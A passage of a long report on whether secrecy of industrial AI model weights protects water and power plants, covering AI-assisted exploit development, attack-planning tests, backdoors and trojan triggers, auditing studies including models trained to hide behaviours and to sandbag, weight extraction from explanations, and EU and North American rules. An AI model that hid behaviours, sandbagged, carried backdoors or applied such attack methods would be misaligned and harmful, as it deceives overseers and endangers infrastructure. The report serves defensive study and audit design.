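In these incidents, hiding a model's weights would have made no difference to how the attackers got in.

### Tests: whether AI makes reverse engineering cheaper

Secrecy often relies on the work it takes to understand an undocumented device. In 2026, the security company Forescout tested how much of that work AI can do. Forescout already had a program that exploited a known flaw to run its own code on one model of WAGO controller. It asked Claude to adapt the program to a similar model, for which it had only the firmware (the device's built-in software, in machine-readable form) and a controller to test on.

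Claude found the flaw and crashed the controller fairly easily, but took much longer to get code to run on it. It followed false leads, and several sessions filled their context window before it found out why the code wasn't running. Forescout's researcher switched to a stronger version, Claude Opus 4.6, and pointed it to the right part of the firmware. Claude then discovered that the controller was erasing the code before it could run, and found a way to prevent this. The last stage took 8 hours and 32 minutes of computing, spread over several days, and cost $535.74.

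Once that problem was solved, Claude produced two working versions of the attack within 12 minutes. When Forescout asked it to build something more ambitious, one attempt wrote to the wrong part of memory and destroyed the controller. Forescout concedes that the same researcher might have done the original job faster and more cheaply without AI.

Someone copying a detector out of a controller would face a problem similar to Forescout's, although Forescout didn't try to recover a neural network. They would have to find the weights in unfamiliar firmware and work out how the device uses them. The most laborious part has to be done only once per type of controller, so secrecy would be weakest for widely sold equipment. The destroyed controller, however, suggests that secrecy offers some protection, because an intruder who experiments on a device in service may break it, and the operator would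 notice.

Other tests cover attack planning. *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the security company Frenos gave ten AI models information about industrial targets and asked them to plan the steps of an attack. Three models produced a successful plan in about 90% of attempts. Three others, which Frenos also considered among the most advanced, did so in 18% to 32%. Frenos did not name the models, and nobody carried out the plans.

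Defenders can use the same abilities. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* describes how researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, saved a great deal of time by using Claude to imitate attacks on a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant. Anthropic, Forescout and Frenos all sell related products, so they have an interest in showing that AI matters here. Together, the tests suggest that AI is reducing the effort this kind of work takes, but they don't measure the effort needed to extract a model.

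### A search for a confirmed case

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public, confirmed case of an attacker stealing a model's parameters and using them to craft inputs against a working plant.

The nearest known case is a demonstration on a Tesla Model S. In 2019, Tencent's Keen Security Lab reported that it had taken control of the car's Autopilot computer and used this access to study how the vision software responded to different images. Its researchers made an image that switched on the wipers in dry weather, and they caused the car to steer into the oncoming lane by placing three small stickers on a test road. Tesla replied that drivers can override Autopilot at any time and that it had already fixed the flaw that let the researchers in.

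The lack of a confirmed attack on a plant is weak evidence that secrecy works. Attackers have had easier routes, and plants have only recently begun to rely on learned models. A successful attack of this kind might also go unnoticed, because its purpose is to make the readings look normal. Investigators who found false readings would still have to show that someone had calculated them from stolen weights.

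### Self-reports: what outsiders can reach

In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked 271 people who work with AI what outsiders could do with one of their models. The questions covered the training data, the weights, the ability to submit inputs ("queries"), and the outputs.

| What outsiders could reach | Share of respondents |
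|---|---|
| Queries and outputs | 32.8% |
| Nothing | 25.1% |
| Queries only | 7.4% |
| Everything except the weights | 2.6% |
| Everything except the training data | 1.8% |
| Everything | 1.8% |
| Other combinations | 3.4% |
| Left at least one of the four questions unanswered | 25.1% |

Three-quarters of respondents (75.5%) said that outsiders could not access the model itself, and 7.7% said it was public. Only 4.1% gave outsiders both the weights and a way to submit inputs, which a white-box attack requires. The conditions for a black-box attack with queries were present in 34.6% of cases, about eight times as many. For most of these models, limiting queries and outputs would therefore prevent more attacks than protecting the weights further.

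Most respondents who allowed queries set either a low limit or none. Outsiders were limited to fewer than 100 queries in 15.6% of cases and had no limit in about the same share. Grosse and colleagues pointed out that few attacks published at the time worked with fewer than 100 queries. A limit of that size protects less against newer attacks such as DPAttack.

Almost half the respondents (48.1%) said they fine-tuned third-party models, so attackers may already have surrogates for some of these models.

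These answers come from volunteers the researchers recruited between April and July 2023 through personal contacts, LinkedIn and online groups for AI practitioners. Three-quarters worked for companies based in Europe or North America. Healthcare, cybersecurity and the car industry were well represented, and many of the companies had fewer than 50 employees, so the percentages can't be applied to water or power utilities. Respondents described access as they understood it, and nobody verified their answers. The figures also leave out employees and clients, who may have far more access than a stranger.

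An earlier survey by some of the same researchers, *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022), asked 139 practitioners, recruited in a similar way, about attacks themselves. It found that some had experienced attacks with misleading inputs or corrupted training data, but that ordinary security problems, such as poor access control, worried respondents more. Those who dismissed a type of attack as irrelevant often did so because the way they used the model made the attack impractical. Respondents may have missed some attacks, since only 29% said they knew much about the security of machine learning.

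## Studies of what experts can check with and without the parameters

Rules that keep attackers away from a model's weights usually keep out independent experts too. How much this limits the experts depends on what they want to check. They can measure a detector's everyday accuracy by feeding it readings, but they need a controller's weights, or help from someone who has them, to prove that it will never give a dangerous command.

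### Four checks and the access they need

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need to do more than query a model. White-box access lets them use its weights and gradients, watch its internal calculations and retrain it. "Outside-the-box" access covers the training data, code, documentation and results of the developer's own tests. The table applies these distinctions to four checks on a plant model.

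| Check | Queries only | What the weights add | What development records add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal verification of a controller | A sample of its commands | A proof that covers every input in a range | The plant model and limits the designers assumed |
| Worst-case robustness test | Query and transfer attacks | Gradient attacks, which are faster and more reliable | Which attacks the vendor has already tried |
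| Search for hidden triggers | A chance of hitting on one | Statistical tests of the weights, and searches that work back from a wrong output | Evidence of tampering with the training data |
| Diagnosis after an accident | Replaying the recorded readings | Tracing the error through the network | Which version was running, and what it had learned from |

Casper and colleagues point out that auditors who can only query a model depend on the inputs they think to try. A developer who knows those inputs can also adjust the model to pass without fixing the underlying flaw. However, they argue from earlier research and did not compare auditors with different levels of access.

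### A proof that needs the weights

Suppose a network with two neurons sets how far a valve opens, as a percentage y, from the water level x in metres:

y = 20·max(0, x − 1) − 30·max(0, x − 3)

The engineers must show that the valve never opens beyond 50% at any level from 0 to 4 metres. A quick method bounds each neuron separately. The first outputs between 0 and 3 and the second between 0 and 1, so y is at most 20 × 3 − 30 × 0 = 60. This bound is too loose to prove the 50% limit because it combines the first neuron's output at 4 metres with the second's at 3 metres or below.

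Splitting the range at 3 metres gives the exact answer. Below that level the second neuron is off, so y is at most 20 × 2 = 40. Above it both neurons are on and y = 70 − 10x, which falls from 40 to 30. The valve therefore never opens beyond 40%. Every step uses the weights, which determine where the neurons switch and how steeply y changes between those points. With 50 neurons there can be up to 2⁵⁰ on-off combinations, so verification software has to rule out most of them in groups.

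A tester without the weights might query the network at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 metres and get valve settings of 0, 0, 20, 40 and 30. All five outputs are safe, but a different network could give the same outputs and still open the valve fully at 2.5 metres. More queries would narrow the gaps between tested points but not eliminate them.

The five queries would prove the limit without revealing the weights if the vendor also guaranteed that y never changes by more than 20 points per metre. Between 3 and 4 metres, y then couldn't exceed (40 + 30 + 20)/2 = 45, and elsewhere it couldn't exceed 40. However, someone with the weights would have to establish the guarantee. The method also works only for models with few inputs, because trying five levels of each of C-Town's 43 readings in every combination would take about 10³⁰ queries.

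### Searching for hidden triggers

A hidden trigger, or trojan, is an input pattern that makes a tampered model fail in a way the tamperer chose. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, report on a multi-year programme run by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. They warn that these triggers stay dormant in normal testing. Someone who poisoned an intrusion detector's training data, for example, could later get past the detector by adding the trigger to their traffic.

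The programme's teams developed two main ways to search a trained model. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the parameters. It is quick and works best on small models, provided the searcher has reference models for comparison. Plant models are often small enough, but a utility that trained its own detector may have nothing to compare it with. Trigger inversion works backwards from a wrong output to an input that would cause it. This takes more computing, but Reese and colleagues describe it as arguably the more successful method. Neither method transfers easily from one kind of data to another, and nobody can yet be certain of removing a trigger without damaging the rest of the model.

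An auditor with access to the weights may still fail to find a backdoor. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) describes earlier proofs by Goldwasser and co-authors that an attacker can use digital signatures to plant a backdoor in any class of model, and that no efficient test based on queries can detect it. They also proved that, for one specialised construction and under a cryptographic assumption, even an auditor with all the weights and training data can't tell the tampered model from a clean one.

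### What auditors found at different levels of access

Recent experiments on small prediction models support audits by query more than Casper and colleagues' argument would suggest. In *Computation, not weight access*, Liu and Yang (2026) had a language model, GPT-6 Astra, audit networks that predict death after a brain haemorrhage. They trained one network on simulated records that missed many deaths among women farmers over 65, so it underestimated that group's risk. Using a calculation tool, the auditor identified the group in all three runs where the tool gave it the weights and in all three where the tool gave it only predictions.

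Repairing that network did require the weights. Liu and Yang told the auditor which group to correct and by how much. It made about 93% of the correction but also changed other patients' predictions, and a simple script did slightly better.

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, then used real data from a stroke trial. They planted one flaw in each of 24 models, such as a reversed risk factor or an underestimated group, and mixed these with eight clean models. The auditor found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs using queries alone. All three misses involved the smallest of the reversed effects. A script written for the purpose found all 24 flaws. Both the script and the auditor's instructions were written with the advantage of knowing what kinds of flaw to look for.

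The auditor was much worse at recognising clean models, on which it reported an average of 17 problems per run. Of its 1,089 checkable reports, 60% failed the check that Liu and Yang had set in advance. Most of the failures described real but small effects, while 15% of the checkable reports described something the model didn't do. An engineer would have to sort through the list, although a planted flaw was nearly always at the top.

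These models had 11 to 25 inputs, about as many as a small plant detector, but their flaws were broad enough for random queries to hit. Each underestimated group in the stroke models held at least 6% of patients, and a random sample of 100 patients would include someone from a group that size 99.8% of the time. By contrast, a trigger that needs 30 on/off readings in one exact pattern would take about a billion random queries to find. The auditor could also query the models as often as it liked without consequences. Doing the same in a plant would require a copy of the model kept separate from the live alarms.

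Tests on language models also do not show a simple advantage for white-box access. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to have hidden behaviours and deny them. An AI investigator with ordinary chat access identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool that needed no access to the models' internals raised this to 58.0% by generating many varied prompts. Tools that read or altered the internals helped with some models, but none did as well overall.

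In Taylor, Black and colleagues' *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a team tried to work out which of five language models were deliberately underperforming. The team classified one of the five correctly using prompts and measurements of the models' internals, and two when it could also retrain the models. Training on a single correct example restored the full performance of every underperforming model, but it sometimes improved honest models too. Being able to retrain a model may therefore help an auditor more than being able to look inside it.

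There appears to be no published experiment that gave auditors different levels of access to a plant's detector or controller.

### Testing outcomes and adding fail-safes

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit. Its reasons are that the same tests work on any type of model, the results reflect how the system behaves, and black-box access carries less risk than stronger forms of access. The paper does not settle when auditors need more access.

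Engineers can also make some proofs unnecessary. If a separate device blocks any command to open the valve beyond 50%, nobody has to prove that the network will stay below that limit. In C-Town, a float switch wired directly to the pumps could stop tank T1 from overflowing, regardless of the models' outputs or the falsified readings. An inspector could test the switch by lifting the float.

A fail-safe of this kind protects only against dangers that its designers foresaw. The valve limiter would not stop a command to open the valve to 40% when it should be shut. The fail-safe must also be separate from any system that might fail or be attacked. In the 2026 attacks on US controllers, intruders disabled shutdown functions they could reach over the network.

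### Toyota's code and Volkswagen's

Two disputes over car software, neither involving a learned model, show what confidential access can achieve and what can happen without it.

A 2005 Toyota Camry crashed in Oklahoma in 2007, killing a passenger. The driver, Jean Bookout, blamed unintended acceleration. NASA engineers examined more than 280,000 lines of Toyota's code for the US government and reported in 2011 that they had found no electronic fault that could explain such accelerations. For the lawsuits that followed, Toyota let a team of experts, including the embedded software specialist Michael Barr, study the code in a guarded room with no internet connection. The team worked there for well over a year.

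Barr testified in 2013 that corrupted memory could stop a software task that controlled the throttle, and that several of the car's fail-safes depended on the same task. He also said NASA had relied on incorrect information about the computer's protection against memory errors. Toyota denied that its software had caused the crash, and nobody found direct proof that this fault had occurred in Bookout's car. The jury found Toyota liable.

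NASA's team and Barr's team both had access to the code, so access alone does not explain their different conclusions. Barr's team had more time and checked an assumption that NASA had accepted. Someone testing the car only by driving it would have been unlikely to find a fault that depended on a rare memory error, or to learn that the fail-safes ran in the same software task as the throttle control. The experts' full report stayed confidential, so other engineers could judge only the parts that came out in court.

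Volkswagen's diesel cars carried software that recognised official emissions tests from signs such as speed and steering-wheel position. It turned the pollution controls up during a test and down on the road. US regulators measured emissions in a laboratory and didn't routinely inspect engine code. Volkswagen sold these cars in the United States for about six years before the scheme became public.

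In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University measured exhaust on the road and found, without access to the code, that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. The case therefore supports outcome testing, provided the developer can't predict the test. It also shows a limit of such testing, because the measurements revealed the excess pollution but not its cause. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that it had used software to cheat emissions tests, and independent researchers later found that software by analysing code copied from engine computers.

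### Explanations for operators

An operator who hears an alarm needs to know which sensor or pump to check. Attribution methods partly explain the model's output by scoring how much each reading contributed to it. In *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection*, Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2024) tested eight such methods on 156 manipulations of sensors and actuators from two water testbeds in Singapore and a simulated chemical plant. Four of the methods need only queries to the model, and the other four need its gradients.

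Pointing to the readings with the largest residuals located eight of ten attacks in an earlier test by Kravchik and Shabtai, but it did poorly on the larger set. The attribution methods did better, but only when they analysed readings from the start of the manipulation. Detectors often raised the alarm either immediately or much later, and the scores calculated at those moments were inaccurate. Combining several methods worked better than any single method.

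Attribution may therefore be more useful to accident investigators than to an operator deciding which valve to close. Investigators can use the plant's records to work out when the trouble began and then run the method from that point. If the vendor keeps the weights secret, investigators can still use the four methods that need only queries.

### How explanations leak

Some explanations reveal the parameters. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) studied explanations that show the gradient, or how strongly each input affects the output. For a linear model, the gradient is the list of weights, so a single explanation would reveal all 43 weights of a linear detector for C-Town, and the accompanying score would reveal the bias. An attacker with only scores would need 44 queries.

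For a ReLU network, each explanation gives the attacker the slopes on one side of a fold, which would otherwise take a separate query for each input to measure. For networks with one hidden layer, Milli and colleagues prove that the number of queries depends on the number of neurons and not on the number of inputs. They also copied several image classifiers in practice:

| Model | Queries with gradient explanations | Queries with predictions only |
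|---|---|---|
| Linear model, handwritten digits | 1 | 784 |
| Convolutional network, handwritten digits | 10 | 1,000 |
| Convolutional network, small colour photographs | 100 | 10,000 |

For two larger networks, explanations reduced the number of queries only about tenfold. Smoothing the explanations, which makes them easier to read, gave almost no protection.

Operators seldom need the full gradient. A ranked list of the three most suspicious of 43 sensors has about 74,000 possible values, or 16 bits of information, whereas 43 four-digit scores can carry more than 500 bits. Showing only the list would slow down an attacker collecting explanations, and staff would still know where to look first.

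Even so, an attacker can use an explanation without copying the model. In the dissertation *Attacking Learning-based Models in Smart Grids*, Sánchez Collado (2026) attacked intrusion detectors, industrial camera systems and power-disturbance classifiers in realistic testbeds. Explanations reduced the attacker's uncertainty about which inputs to change, made poisoning training data more efficient, and helped the attacker copy models. Sánchez Collado also tested a form of moving-target defence that spreads importance over more inputs, and reports that it made an intrusion detector considerably more robust with little downside.

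The most influential input to a model is not always the best one to attack. In *A Defense-Aware Explainable AI Framework for Feature-Level Vulnerability Analysis*, Chowdhury, Li and Wang (2026) examine models that calculate how to run a power grid cheaply within its limits. They point out that attack detectors compare readings with each other, so a false value in an influential input may be easy to notice. A utility that protects sensors strictly in order of influence could leave more dangerous targets exposed, and an attacker who follows the same ranking could get caught.

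### Giving experts access without publishing the model

Several arrangements let outsiders check a model or method while its owner limits what they can take away.

| Arrangement | What the experts see | Evidence of use | What can still leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secured room | Everything, on the owner's computers | The Toyota lawsuits | Whatever the experts remember or note down |
| Structured access | Results of tests they run on the model remotely | Common for language models, mostly as queries | Parameters hidden in the results |
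| Audit inside an enclave | Only the results both sides have agreed to release | Pilot projects | The released results, and the weights if someone breaks the enclave |
| Cryptographic proof | Proof that a hidden model has a stated property or gave a stated output | Laboratory demonstrations | The stated property or output itself |
| Synthetic grid | A complete but fictional grid | Widespread in research | Very little, if its makers used only public data |

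A secured room allows the most thorough examination, but it is slow and expensive, and an expert could easily memorise an alarm threshold. Structured access can cost less. Casper and colleagues describe a strong form of it, "de facto white-box" access, in which auditors can run any process on a model but can't copy its parameters.

Plant models are harder to protect from copying than large language models because they are much smaller. In Liu and Yang's stroke study, the auditor's tool could return up to 20,000 characters per call. A dishonest auditor who got the tool to print the weights at eight characters each could copy a 5,000-weight detector in two calls. An owner would need to restrict the tool's output to agreed summaries, such as the smallest change to the readings that silences the alarm. An attacker could use these summaries too, though less easily than the weights.

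In an enclave, the owner supplies the weights and the auditor supplies the tests, and neither sees what the other supplied. This also prevents the owner from tuning the model to the tests. But an owner who controls the hardware could fake the result using the attacks that forged attestation reports. The auditor would do better to use a machine in a building that neither side controls alone.

A vendor can publish a fingerprint of the weights and then use a cryptographic proof to prove a statement about them without revealing them. In the valve example, the vendor could prove that y never changes by more than 20 points per metre, and a regulator could complete the check with five queries. The regulator has to know which property to ask for, so this method can't uncover an unexpected fault. Someone also has to confirm that the valve is running the model with that fingerprint.

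Synthetic grids avoid the problem by leaving out the secret data. Engineers at Texas A&M University have built a fictional 2,000-bus grid set in Texas, which statistically resembles a real grid but contains no real line data. Outsiders can use it to find weaknesses in a method, as researchers have done with the C-Town water network. But they can't use such models to discover that a particular utility has set a threshold badly or trained its detector on data from a month when a pump was broken.

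### The case for publishing the model

Open publication goes further than any of these arrangements because experts whom nobody thought to invite can also check the model. Hintersdorf, Struppek and Kersting (2023), in *Balancing Transparency and Risk*, accept that publishing a model's weights makes attacks easier, but still consider open models an important resource. They suggest reducing the risk through security audits, cooperation among users and responsible disclosure of flaws. Outsiders found flaws that the developers had missed in both Cylance's virus scanner and the published defence against model copying.

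Finding a flaw sooner helps only if operators can then fix it. Cylance could fix one within days, but a plant may have to wait for a planned shutdown to install a retrained model. Each plant with its own detector also has to repeat the work. Attackers can use a published flaw until the plant installs the fix. This risk is a stronger reason to delay publishing a flaw than to keep experts from looking for one.

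A vendor can also publish the architecture, the training code and a version of the detector trained on public testbed data, so that outsiders can look for errors in the design, while keeping the weights and thresholds used in each plant private. A detector trained on a testbed would be a poor surrogate for one trained on a particular utility's pumps and tanks. But knowing the type of model helped attackers on the power-system data, so before releasing the public version, a vendor should test how well attacks on it transfer to the private ones.

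## What laws and official guidance keep secret and what they disclose

Operators and vendors aren't entirely free to decide who may see a plant's model, because laws and official guidance require or advise them to keep some information from outsiders and to give other information to customers or regulators. These documents show how authorities want to divide access, but none includes a test of whether the division works. The international guidance on AI in operational technology is voluntary. The EU's AI Act is binding, but its main duties for water and electricity models don't start until December 2027. North American electricity rules have bound utilities for years.

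### Guarding plant data and questioning vendors

In December 2025, CISA and its partners published joint guidance that is voluntary and doesn't override any existing legal duty. They ask operators to keep their own data secret but to demand openness from vendors.

The guidance covers two kinds of data. Engineering data, such as network diagrams, logic diagrams and safety information, stays useful to attackers for a long time. Process measurements, such as pressures and flow rates, are useful for less time. But if a vendor trains a model on them, the model may retain them in statistical form, and others may later be able to extract them. CISA therefore advises operators to control who can view or change their data, to find out how vendors use it, and not to share sensitive data with AI models, especially those hosted outside their organisation.

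From vendors, operators should demand:

- a contract that gives explicit details of a product's AI features;
- a software bill of materials (SBOM), which is a list of a program's components, and information about where its AI models come from and where they are hosted;
- a warning if the vendor finds signs that the AI can give bad advice or take a wrong action;
- control over when AI features are switched on or off.

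Operators should also ask for outputs that come with a clear account of how the system reached them.

The requests for secrecy and transparency are compatible because they concern different audiences. An operator can keep plant data from attackers and, to some extent, from vendors, and still receive information that the vendor already has. Neither request requires the operator to publish anything.

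However, information that a vendor gives an operator can also reach an attacker. If the supply-chain details name the public image network that the vendor fine-tuned to spot leaks at the plant, anyone who obtains them knows which network to download as a surrogate. The operator should still keep these details, and protect them, because it needs them to find out whether a flaw in the public network affects its plant.

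The guidance makes no recommendation about model weights, including whether vendors should give them to operators or whether operators should protect them like engineering data. Its warning about process measurements implies that weights trained on such data need protection too. It also refers readers to *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, a 2024 guide from the US National Security Agency and its partners, which recommends isolating the storage that holds a model's weights.

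CISA says less about independent experts than about vendors. It recommends regular audits and red teaming, in which testers try to break the system, but doesn't specify what access the testers need. It also lets operators rely on proof that a vendor has carried out its own security audits. CISA considers it an open question whether current explanation tools are adequate for operational technology (OT).

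### Nuclear power

CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC's *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024) sets out the shared views of the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators. It has less legal force than the OT guidance, since the regulators state that it is neither a requirement nor guidance. They want developers to document why a system is safe and secure in a way that users, developers and regulators can all understand, but they don't discuss who may see the weights.

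They do explain why test results alone won't satisfy them. Most AI systems are so complex that testing can't give much assurance of safety, and nobody has a method for calculating how likely an AI component is to fail. Reactor operators can memorise the logic circuits they rely on and notice when one malfunctions, but they can't do this with a neural network.

The regulators therefore suggest relying on the surrounding equipment, such as a conventional device that keeps the AI's outputs within a safe range, like the valve limiter described earlier.

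The regulators don't expect agreed AI standards for nuclear power in the near future. Until those exist, they advise developers to start from existing standards and guides, including the International Atomic Energy Agency's guides on computer security. The agency's guides are advice to governments and bind a plant only if its national regulator adopts them.

Older US nuclear rules allow different audiences to see different versions of a document. A company that sends trade secrets to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can ask the agency to withhold them from the public. It has to justify the request in a sworn statement, and it normally supplies a second version with the secrets removed. A vendor could use this procedure for an AI model, so that the agency's staff would see the weights while the public saw the test results.

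### Which plant models the EU AI Act covers

The EU AI Act's main duties apply to "high-risk" systems. These include AI safety components used in managing road traffic or supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, redefined a safety component as one whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or whose failure would endanger them. Systems used only for convenience or to improve performance don't count, unless their failure would be dangerous.

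A model that monitors water pressure to prevent a burst main would probably be high-risk, while one that only helps schedule routine maintenance might not be. Anomaly detectors like those in the water experiments are harder to classify. The Act's recitals explain the law but aren't binding, and one of them excludes components used solely for cybersecurity. The high-risk duties may therefore not apply to a detector sold purely to catch intruders, even though intruders have a strong reason to mislead it.

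The amendments also postponed the high-risk duties:

| Where the AI is used | When the high-risk duties apply |
|---|---|
| Water, gas, heating, electricity and road traffic | From 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026 |
| Certain regulated products, such as lifts and pressure equipment | From 2 August 2028, instead of 2 August 2027 |
| Factory machinery | Through separate machinery rules, which must apply by 2 August 2028 |
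| Vehicles | Through vehicle law, with no date set in the AI Act |

Many existing models will stay exempt. If a vendor sells a system before the relevant date, the duties apply only if its design later changes significantly, and it is unclear whether retraining a detector would count as such a change. The vendor can keep selling new units of the same model as long as the design stays the same. Because controllers stay in service for so long, some plants could be running exempt models into the 2040s. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, and this deadline may apply to some publicly owned utilities.

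### What the Act requires vendors to disclose and protect

The Act calls the company that develops a system the provider and the organisation that uses it the deployer. If a water utility bought a detector from a vendor, the vendor would be the provider and the utility would be the deployer.

According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, deployers are entitled to enough information to understand a system's outputs and use them properly. The provider must supply instructions that include the system's tested accuracy and the known circumstances that could reduce it. A utility could use this information to decide when to distrust an alarm. But Article 13 doesn't entitle the utility to the weights, which it would need for the formal proofs described earlier.

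Providers must also protect their systems. The European Commission's *Article 15* lists adversarial examples and breaches of confidentiality among the threats. Keeping the weights secret could help with both, but a provider that did nothing else would have a weak case that it had complied. Attackers without the weights have misled many models in experiments, and the article treats adversarial examples as a separate threat.

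Article 15 also requires resilience to ordinary errors and faults. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) points out that a model's outputs can change without an attack, for example when new data differ from the training data. In a plant, this could happen after engineers replace a pump. Keeping the parameters secret does not protect against such errors, and it may stop the plant's engineers from finding them.

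In 2026 the European Union also added to the AI Act a provision from the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for products with digital elements. Regulators treat a high-risk system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's conditions as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act.

When a contractor adapts a vendor's model so heavily that the contractor becomes its legal provider, the amended Act requires the vendor to share documentation and known failure modes, and to give the contractor "targeted technical access" for testing. This access need not include a copy of the weights. A vendor can avoid these duties by clearly stating in advance that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one.

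### When regulators and assessors can look inside

Market surveillance authorities, the national regulators that enforce the Act, have broader access rights than deployers. Under *Article 74* of the Act, providers must give them full access to a high-risk system's documentation and its training, validation and testing data when the authorities need it for their work. The documentation covers the system's design and the reasons for important design choices, and includes signed test reports.

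Source code is harder to get. Under the Act, an authority must show that it needs the code to check whether the system complies, and that tests and checks based on the provider's data and documentation have been exhausted or have proved insufficient. Looking inside the system is therefore a last resort. This may work for a fault that shows up in tests, but it works less well for a hidden trigger, because ordinary tests would probably miss it and give the authority no reason to ask for the code.

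Article 74 of the EU AI Act doesn't mention weights, and a provider could argue that they are neither documentation nor source code. An authority could reply that the EU's general law on market surveillance already lets it demand access to a product's embedded software when needed to check compliance. The high-risk duties haven't started yet, so whether an authority can demand the weights of a plant model remains untested.

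Annex VII of the Act allows notified bodies, the independent organisations that certify products, to ask for access to a trained model, including its relevant parameters. They can do this if all other reasonable ways of checking the system have proved insufficient. The 2026 amendments keep this right for regulated products such as lifts, though some manufacturers can avoid outside assessment by following approved standards.

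The Act's clearest right to inspect weights doesn't extend to the models on its high-risk list that protect water and electricity supplies, because their providers assess their own systems. The only systems on that list that may need a notified body are biometric ones, such as face recognition.

Authorities and notified bodies must keep the information they receive confidential. The European Commission's *Recital 167* lists reasons that include protecting trade secrets and public and national security. Under Article 78, authorities must also request only the data they strictly need, store it securely, and delete it once they no longer need it. Deletion leaves fewer copies that could leak, but an authority that has deleted a model must ask for it again to re-examine it after a later accident.

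The EU AI Act gives the public little information about AI systems used in critical infrastructure. Providers of many other high-risk systems must list them in a public EU database, but providers of infrastructure systems register them nationally instead. People also have a right to an explanation of certain decisions that affect them, but this right does not cover decisions made using infrastructure systems.

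### Reporting accidents

Under the EU's AI Act, providers must report serious incidents to the authorities. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, defines an incident as serious if an AI system's failure leads, directly or indirectly, to death, a breach of fundamental rights, serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. Providers have up to two days to report such a disruption and usually 15 days to report other serious incidents. If another EU law already gives the provider equivalent reporting duties, that law mostly applies instead.

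If an intruder misled a detector and a tank overflowed for an hour, the provider might not have to report it, because the disruption would be reversible and the damage might be small. But the incident could be the first evidence that a crafted attack works on a real plant. If the provider did report it, the report would go to an authority bound by confidentiality, so other utilities with the same detector would learn of the attack only if the authority or the vendor warned them.

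### Grid information in North America

North American electricity regulators have restricted information about control systems for much longer. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) removed many documents from public view, and in 2003 it set up a procedure for releasing them to people with a legitimate need. The protected material, now called critical energy/electric infrastructure information, includes engineering details that could help someone plan an attack. It is exempt from the US freedom of information law, but researchers can apply for it if they explain why they need it and sign a confidentiality agreement.

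The restricted files include something close to the matrix H that an attacker needs for false data injection. Transmission companies regularly send computer models of their networks to FERC, and these models show how the lines connect and what their electrical properties are. An outsider can't simply download them, but the restriction doesn't stop an eavesdropper from learning the grid's behaviour from its readings.

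The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory security standards for utilities in the United States and much of Canada. Its standard CIP-011 requires utilities to identify and protect any information they hold that someone could use to break into or threaten their more important grid control systems. It also requires them to keep anyone from recovering that information from equipment they reuse or throw away. CIP-004 requires them to authorise access to the information according to need and to review that access at least every 15 months. NERC's auditors can still examine the protected information.

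NERC's definition gives security procedures and network layouts as examples but doesn't mention model weights, so a utility would have to decide whether someone could use its detector's weights to threaten the grid. Two utilities with the same detector could decide differently, and the one that left its copy unprotected would expose both utilities' detectors.

No study appears to have measured whether these rules prevent attacks. The available evidence is indirect:

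- **A leak.** In 2018 NERC announced a $2.7 million penalty against a utility, later identified as Pacific Gas and Electric, for breaking earlier versions of the information rules. A contractor had copied the utility's data to its own network, where more than 30,000 records about equipment were open to the internet for 70 days. The rules made the leak expensive but hadn't prevented it.
- **The value of public information to attackers.** In *Mapping the Risks* (2004), Baker and colleagues at RAND examined 629 US government sources of geographic data that were open to the public. They judged that fewer than 6% might be useful to an attacker and that none was essential, often because attackers could get the same information elsewhere. Their study covered maps and similar data, which are easier to replace than a detector's weights.
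- **Lost lessons.** NERC used to publish descriptions of utilities' security violations without naming the utilities. In 2020 FERC and NERC decided to withhold these filings entirely, partly because the details could reveal which utility was involved and where it was weak. Outside researchers lost a source of information about which protections fail in practice.

The restrictions also encouraged researchers to build synthetic grids, such as the fictional Texas one.

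### Who can see what

The table shows how these documents apply to a water or electricity model bought from a vendor. The EU entries assume the model is high-risk and the duties have taken effect. "No right" means that none of the documents grants access, though a contract could.

| | Weights | Alarm thresholds | Test results | Incident reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Operator** | No right | Usually sets or holds them | EU: a summary in the instructions. OT guidance: ask the vendor for proof of security audits | Has its own; the OT guidance advises asking vendors for warnings about faults |
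| **Vendor** | Holds them if it trained the model | No right to settings the operator chose | EU: must keep them on file | EU: must report serious incidents to the regulator |
| **Regulator** | EU: unclear, and probably a last resort. NERC: auditors can see them if the utility holds them as protected information | EU: in the vendor's documentation, unless the operator set them. NERC: as for weights | EU: full access where needed | EU: receives reports of serious incidents. North America: utilities report certain cyber incidents to the authorities |
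| **Independent auditor** | No right; the EU's last-resort access for notified bodies doesn't cover these models | No right | No right | No right |
| **Public** | No right | No right | No right | No general right; sees what authorities or companies choose to publish |
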